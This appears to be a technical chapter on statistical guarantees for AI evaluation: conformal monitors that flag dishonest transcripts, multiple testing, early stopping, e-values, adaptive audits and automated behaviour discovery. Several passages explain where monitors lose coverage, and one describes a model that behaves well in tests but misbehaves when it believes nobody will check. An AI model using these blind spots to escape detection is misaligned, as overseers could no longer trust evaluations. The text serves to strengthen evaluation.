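Suppose an evaluator calibrates on 100 honest transcripts, 80 about programming and 20 about medicine, but honest users in deployment ask about each equally often. Each programming transcript gets a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and each medical one gets 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. A new medical transcript arrives, and four calibration transcripts score at least as high, one about programming and three about medicine. The ordinary p-value is 5/101, or just under 5%, so the monitor would raise an alarm. The weighted p-value is 10.625/102.5, or 10.4%, so the monitor wouldn't raise one.

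The correction reduces precision. The 100 weighted transcripts give about as much precision as 64 unweighted ones, by a standard approximation, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$. The loss is much larger for a topic that was rare in calibration. If a topic makes up 1% of the calibration transcripts and half of those in deployment, its weight is about 50. With 100 calibration transcripts in those proportions, a new transcript on that topic can't get a p-value below 1/3, so it can never trigger an alarm. If calibration never included the topic, no finite weight can correct for it.

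The evaluator also has to know the weights, because estimating them makes the guarantee only approximate. Weighting assumes that transcripts of the same kind get the same distribution of scores in calibration and in deployment. A change of temperature violates this assumption. So does peer pressure, as Hu and Su point out. The questions are the same as before, so every weight is 1 and the correction has no effect. Treating the invented conversation as part of the question doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker can keep changing the conversation, so there is no fixed distribution from which to calculate a weight.

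### How much coverage can be lost?

Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues proved a bound in 2023 that covers any kind of change, including changes in how a model scores the same question. The evaluator gives each calibration case $Z_i$ a weight $v_i$ between 0 and 1, which she has to fix without looking at the data. If the cases are independent, coverage is at least

$$1 - \alpha - \frac{2\sum_i v_i\,\text{TV}(Z_i, Z_{\text{new}})}{1 + \sum_i v_i},$$

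where TV is again the total variation distance, here between the distributions of an old case and the new one.

For a monitor, the last term is the most the false-alarm rate can rise. Suppose 50 of its calibration transcripts are from this week, at a distance of 0.01 from a new transcript, and 50 are from last month, at a distance of 0.10. With equal weights, a nominal 5% false-alarm rate could be as high as 15.9%. If the evaluator gives last month's transcripts a weight of 0.2 each, the limit falls to 9.9%, but the lower weight also raises the smallest possible p-value from 1/101 to 1/61 and makes the cut-off less precise.

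Li and colleagues prove a similar result for permutation tests in linear models. They weight the reshuffles, and the upper limit on the false-positive rate then rises gradually with the distance between the distributions of the original and reshuffled errors. If the errors are exchangeable, this distance is zero and the original guarantee holds.

In practice, nobody knows these distances. An evaluator might assume that last month's transcripts are at a distance of 0.10 from today's, but she can't use the theorem to check that assumption. The bound also helps little when the change is large. For coverage on MMLU-Pro to fall from 90% to 64%, the average distance between calibration and deployment scores must have been at least 0.26. A correct bound would have allowed for a loss that large, but it would not have restored any coverage.

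### Which failures leave traces in the data?

Correlation between samples of one question is easy to detect, because the evaluator can measure it by sampling the question repeatedly. A shared template is harder to find if she doesn't know how the questions were written, though she can look for groups of similar questions that the model tends to get right or wrong together. She can't detect a disturbance that affects a whole session equally from that session alone, so she has to run several sessions and compare them.

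Drift can show up in the order of the data. If an evaluator sends the same prompts throughout an evaluation and nothing changes, the dates on the responses are exchangeable, so she can shuffle the dates to test whether early responses differ from late ones. This can reveal a silent update after it happens, but not a future update or one that changes behaviour only on prompts she didn't send.

A change in settings also shifts the scores, but in deployment the evaluator usually doesn't know which transcripts are honest. Suppose a monitor with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% begins to flag 12% of transcripts. All the transcripts may be honest, with the false-alarm rate now at 12%. Or the false-alarm rate may still be 5%, with about 9% of transcripts dishonest, if the monitor catches 80% of those. To tell which is true, people have to check a random sample of the flagged transcripts.

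Selection and evaluation awareness may leave no trace in the data an analyst examines. If reviewers dropped the 10% most suspicious transcripts, the remaining 90% can still be exchangeable with one another, and so can the test responses of a model that behaves well in every test. A log of the excluded transcripts would reveal the selection. To detect evaluation awareness, the analyst needs responses from real use, and even those may not help if the model misbehaves too rarely to show up in the sample, or only when it believes that nobody will check.

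## What happens when evaluators run many tests or stop early?

A 5% false-positive rate applies to a single test that the evaluator planned before seeing the data. Suppose a developer trains 20 variants of a model, all just above the danger threshold, and submits each for a safety certificate. Each variant has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%, and the developer can release that one.

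Running many tests doesn't raise the error rate if a model has to pass all of them, only if passing any one is enough. Suppose a certificate requires passing separate tests for biological, chemical and cyber risks. A model that is dangerous in one of these areas has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that area, so it has at most a 5% chance of getting the certificate.

### Stopping at a good moment

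A model passes the test for a harm rate below 1% if it produces no harmful outputs in 299 prompts, at most one in 473, or at most two in 628. These tests are valid only if the evaluator chooses the number of prompts in advance. If she instead starts with 299 prompts, extends the run to 473 if the model fails, and then to 628 if it fails again, a model with a harm rate of exactly 1% will pass 9.3% of the time.

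More frequent checks produce more false positives. Patra and Jha simulated a two-group study with no real effect and checked the results 100 times as the data came in. Stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 produced a false positive in 37.6% of the simulated studies. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that an evaluator who never has to stop is certain to reject a true null eventually. Each time her dataset grows a hundredfold, the old data hardly affect the result, so she has a nearly independent 5% chance of a false positive.

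### Choosing the analysis afterwards

A permutation test is valid for any statistic, but the evaluator has to choose the statistic without looking at the results. Suppose she compares two versions of a model on accuracy, refusals, answer length, hedging and politeness, and reports only the smallest p-value. If the five p-values are independent and she uses a 5% significance threshold, her false-positive rate is 23%. She would have a similar problem if she read the answers, noticed that refusals looked different, and tested only refusals.

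If an evaluator can list the statistics she considered, she can make the choice part of the test. Suppose she considered five statistics. For every reshuffle, she computes all five p-values and keeps the smallest. She then compares the smallest p-value from the real data with the smallest ones from the reshuffles. The test is exact again, because the smallest of five p-values is itself a statistic. She can't do this if she chose the statistic by intuition, because she can't repeat that choice on a thousand reshuffled datasets.

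Preregistration, which means publicly recording the plan before collecting the data, prevents both problems if she follows the plan. The plan should state the hypotheses, statistic, sample size, exclusions and stopping rule. Patra and Jha cite a comparison of psychology articles in which 96% of ordinary articles supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of articles that journals had accepted before the results existed. Part of this gap may arise because researchers use the second format for riskier hypotheses. A plan can also contain mistakes. OpenAI had to correct a preregistered comparison after seeing the outcomes.

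### Correcting for the number of tests

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 tests and an overall level of 0.05, each test uses 0.05/20, or 0.0025. The chance of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so it is at most 5%, even if the tests depend on one another.

The correction reduces power. By the bell-curve approximation, a one-sided test with 80% power at the 5% level has 37% power at the 0.25% level. An evaluator who runs four permutation tests, each with four scores per group, can never reject a null hypothesis, because the smallest possible p-value, 1/70, is above the corrected level. The correction also requires an honest count of the tests, and for Mistral-7B on ARC-Easy the verdict depended on that count.

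An evaluator who screens thousands of transcripts may accept a few false alarms if most of the alarms are real. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of her rejections that are false. She sorts her $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{kq}{m},$$

where $q$ is the target rate. She then rejects the nulls with the $k$ smallest p-values.

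Suppose ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018, 0.03 and five above 0.2, and the target is 10%. The fifth p-value is below its limit of 0.05 and the larger ones are all above theirs, so she rejects five nulls. Bonferroni at 10% would reject only two. The reasoning behind the rule is that a cut-off of 0.03 should produce at most $10 \times 0.03 = 0.3$ false positives on average, which is 6% of five rejections.

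The false discovery rate is a poor standard for a serious accusation against one developer. If nine of ten nulls have tiny p-values, the tenth needs only a p-value of 0.10 to be rejected as well. An evaluator who intends to make such an accusation should use Bonferroni.

### Many transcripts, one calibration set

The basic guarantee for Benjamini-Hochberg assumes independent p-values, but conformal p-values that share a calibration set are not independent. For example, if the honest calibration transcripts happen to have unusually low suspicion scores, every new transcript will look more suspicious than it should.

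Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure still works, because the dependence is positive. When one honest transcript gets a low p-value, the others are more likely to as well, so the list of flagged transcripts tends to be longer and each false alarm is a smaller share of it. Their proof assumes continuous scores and honest transcripts that are independent of one another and of the calibration data. The limit holds on average over calibration sets, as the false-alarm guarantee does.

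Other ways of handling many p-values are less robust. If the evaluator uses Fisher's method to test whether any transcript is dishonest, the small correlations between the p-values add up. Bates and colleagues showed that with three times as many new transcripts as calibration transcripts, the method's false-positive rate rises from 5% to 20.5% in large samples. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the rate is at least 71.7%.

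Screening many transcripts also requires a large calibration set. With 99 calibration transcripts, no p-value can be below 0.01. If the evaluator screens 1,000 new transcripts with a 10% target, she can flag k transcripts only if $0.01 \le k \times 0.0001$, so she will flag either at least 100 or none. If only 20 are dishonest, she will probably flag none. With 999 calibration transcripts, she could flag as few as ten.

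### Betting against the null

The corrections above apply to a fixed set of tests. An evaluator who wants to check her results continuously can use e-values. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) defines an e-value as a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 when the null is true. An e-value can be read as the money a gambler has after staking $1 against the null, at odds that are fair or unfavourable to her if the null is true.

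Suppose the null is that at least 1% of a model's outputs are harmful. The evaluator starts with $1 and bets before each prompt that the output will be harmless. If it is, her money grows by 0.91%, and if it is harmful, she loses 90%. At a harm rate of exactly 1%, her money is multiplied on average by

$$0.99 \times \frac{0.999}{0.99} + 0.01 \times \frac{0.001}{0.01} = 1,$$

so the bet is fair. At a higher harm rate she loses money on average. Each fraction is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the output if the harm rate is 0.1% divided by its probability if the rate is 1%.

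She certifies the model if her money ever reaches $20. Jean Ville's inequality guarantees that this happens at most 5% of the time if the null is true, however often she checks. A gambler who can't borrow can't make a fair game profitable on average by choosing when to quit. So if she quits on reaching $20, she still has at most $1 on average. If she reached $20 more than 5% of the time, her average would be above $1.

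The size of the bet affects how soon she can certify the model, but not the false-positive rate:

| Bet | Money after a harmless output | Money after a harmful output | Prompts needed, none harmful | Prompts needed, one harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake everything | × 1.0101 | × 0 | 299 | Impossible |
| Expect a rate of 0.1% | × 1.0091 | × 0.1 | 332 | 587 |
| Expect a rate of 0.5% | × 1.0051 | × 0.5 | 595 | 734 |

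Staking everything reproduces the ordinary 299-prompt test, in which one harmful output ends the run. The middle bet needs 33 more clean prompts but can recover from a harmful output. If the model's true harm rate is 0.1%, the logarithm of her money grows by an average of 0.00674 per prompt with the middle bet. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) shows that the average number of prompts needed to reach the target is roughly the logarithm of the target divided by this growth rate, or about 445 here. She will eventually certify the model, whereas the 299-prompt test would fail it about a quarter of the time. At a true rate of 0.5%, the middle bet tends to lose money, while the most cautious bet takes about 1,940 prompts on average to reach the target.

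She can also change her bet as she learns about the model, as long as she sets each bet before seeing the next output. Brannath and Fischer (2026), in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, prove that such tests are formally equivalent to the adaptive designs that clinical trials have used for decades. They also point out that someone can later continue an inconclusive experiment. If one institute ends with an e-value of 5, and another tests the same null on fresh prompts and gets an e-value of 4, they can multiply the two to get 20. The combined e-value is valid even if the second institute ran its test only because the first result looked promising.

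This flexibility somewhat reduces the test's power. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) explains that the actual false-positive rate can be well below the nominal one. In Patra and Jha's simulation with 100 checks, it was 2.2%. An evaluator who knows the maximum number of prompts she will run can sometimes calculate a target below $20 and regain some of the lost power.

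Betting does not fix dependence between prompts. The bet is fair only if, under the null, each output has at least a 1% chance of being harmful given all the earlier outputs. When a prompt has already produced a harmless output, the chance that a paraphrase of it produces a harmful one may be below 1%.

### Estimating a score while watching it

The same idea gives intervals that remain valid at every check. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, run a separate bet against every possible value of a model's accuracy on a benchmark. The interval consists of the values whose bets have not yet reached $20. With at least 95% probability, it contains the true accuracy throughout the evaluation, even if the evaluator uses earlier answers to choose the next question. Picking questions uniformly at random sometimes worked better than using more adaptive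 rules.

Some tools for early stopping lack this guarantee. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents optstop, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that can stop sampling once its estimate of a score is precise enough. In nine validation settings, it would have cut the number of planned trials by 57% to 97% and changed the score by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Stopping when an interval is narrow is less dangerous than stopping when a result is significant, because the evaluator isn't waiting for a desired answer. But in a simulation, optstop's statistical model for right-or-wrong answers produced nominal 94% intervals that contained the true value only about 80% of the time. Pilditch therefore promises a specified interval width but not a specified error rate. The method also requires exchangeable observations and a random order of questions. When a model succeeds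 less than 1% of the time, the interval can become narrow before any success has appeared, so by default optstop treats the interval as five times as wide. An evaluator could use optstop to estimate a capability with fewer questions, but a safety certificate needs a method with a proven error rate.

### Auditors who go looking for failures

Auditors often look for a system's weak spots and choose each test case in light of the earlier results. The average score on such cases says little about the system's average performance. Zhou and colleagues therefore test two opposed null hypotheses:

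- **The model's null** is that the system has no failure mode. Every group of inputs that makes up at least, say, 5% of use scores at or above a threshold.
- **The auditor's null** is that, within a set budget of cases, her strategy will settle on groups that score below the threshold.

Rejecting the model's null means that the system has a failure mode, and rejecting the auditor's null means that it passed this audit. The two nulls can't both be true, so an evaluator can run both tests without a Bonferroni correction.

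In each round, the auditor picks a group, draws a case from it at random and bets that the system will fail. Suppose the threshold is 85% accuracy and she bets on 60%. A wrong answer multiplies her money by 0.40/0.15, or 2.67, and a right one by 0.60/0.85, or 0.71. Four wrong answers in a row would take her past $20. To test the auditor's null, she bets in the opposite direction, but only after she has used up the budget. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test of this null can have useful power before then, because her strategy might still find a failure.

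The experiments used 448 graduate-level science questions and simulated systems that were worse at chemistry. An auditor who learned from earlier answers found the failures more often than one who sampled evenly across known subject groups. No method reported a failure mode when none existed. Some audits reached a verdict after as few as 20 observations, but the fastest, at 15 to 25, came from an auditor who already knew where the system was weak.

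They also audited a system that extracts social information, such as patients' housing problems, from clinical notes. It agreed with human reviewers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time in its worst category. The adaptive auditor concentrated on the weak categories without advance information about which ones were weak.

A pass is harder to interpret. In the science experiment, the auditors with fixed plans often missed the failure and passed a flawed system. These passes were statistically correct because the null hypothesis was about the auditor's strategy, and that strategy had failed to find the flaw. A pass shows that the system has no failure mode only if the auditor's choices would eventually settle on groups below the threshold whenever a failing group exists. Even then, passing is equivalent to robustness only in the limit of a large budget.

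The audit's own data can't show that the auditor is strong enough. Even a perfect auditor would certify only groups above the minimum size. A system could fail on every request about one dangerous pathogen and still satisfy the model's null, because such requests make up far less than 5% of use.

### Automated searches for behaviours

Developers now also use language models to search for patterns in other models' behaviour. Madras, Wang and colleagues tested five such methods at Google DeepMind in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026). The search agents looked for patterns such as a model writing longer recipes in French than in English, or an image generator favouring certain cat colours. The researchers then checked each reported pattern with 100 new queries.

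Without statistical safeguards, the methods had false discovery rates of 0.4 to 0.95, so in the worst cases almost everything they reported was wrong. The rate could depend heavily on which agent did the search. On the recipe task, one method had a rate of 0.83 with a Gemini model and 0.08 with a Claude model.

Madras and colleagues first added a safeguard to the existing methods. The agent spends half of its queries on finding candidate patterns, and the other half provides fresh data to test them. Each p-value becomes an e-value through a formula such as $E = 0.5/\sqrt{p}$. The eBH procedure, a version of Benjamini-Hochberg for e-values, then finds the largest $k$ for which

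$$\frac{k\,E_{[k]}}{K} \ge \frac{1}{\alpha},$$

where $E_{[k]}$ is the $k$-th largest e-value, $K$ the maximum number of candidates and $\alpha$ the target rate. With ten candidates and a target of 0.1, a single discovery needs an e-value of 100, while five discoveries need at least 20 each.

The guarantee holds no matter how the e-values depend on one another, which suits an agent whose hypotheses overlap. But an e-value of 20 requires a p-value of about 0.0006 under this formula, whereas ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg would accept five discoveries with p-values up to 0.05. Madras and colleagues regain some power by scaling up the e-values where they know the null distribution. Even so, the existing methods lost an average of 36% of their true discoveries when the safeguard was added, for the same number of queries.

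It brought false discovery rates close to the 0.1 target overall. The averages were 0.02 or lower on text tasks but ranged from 0.07 to 0.19 on image tasks, and one method reached 0.29 on a single task. Madras and colleagues suspect that some of the agents' hypotheses were too vague to test properly.

The paper's own method, DISCO, recovers statistical power by using the number of hypotheses the agent actually tested instead of a maximum fixed in advance. If the maximum is 50 and the agent tests only ten, ordinary eBH requires e-values five times as large as necessary. Using the actual number is normally unsafe, because an agent could stop proposing hypotheses as soon as a false one looked convincing. In its standard form, DISCO hides the target model's outputs from the part of the agent that chooses hypotheses and shows that part only a coarse category for the evidence so far. DISCO also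 stops testing a hypothesis after three rounds or once its e-value reaches 50.

DISCO made about seven true discoveries per run, while a simpler e-value method that fixed the maximum in advance made about four. DISCO's estimated false discovery rate averaged about 0.01. The version of the guarantee used in these experiments applies to a particular run and can fail, but Madras and colleagues estimate that the chance it holds is about 97% on average.

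The proof assumes that each output depends only on its own prompt. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations violates this, as does an agent that can read files from previous runs, so the evaluator has to clear the memory and files between queries. DISCO also requires valid p-values with a known distribution under the null. A discovery may hold only for prompts worded the way the agent worded them.

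All the behaviours in these experiments were harmless, and nobody has shown that DISCO finds deception or sabotage equally well. The false discovery rate also doesn't measure how many behaviours the agent missed, so an agent that reports nothing has a rate of zero.
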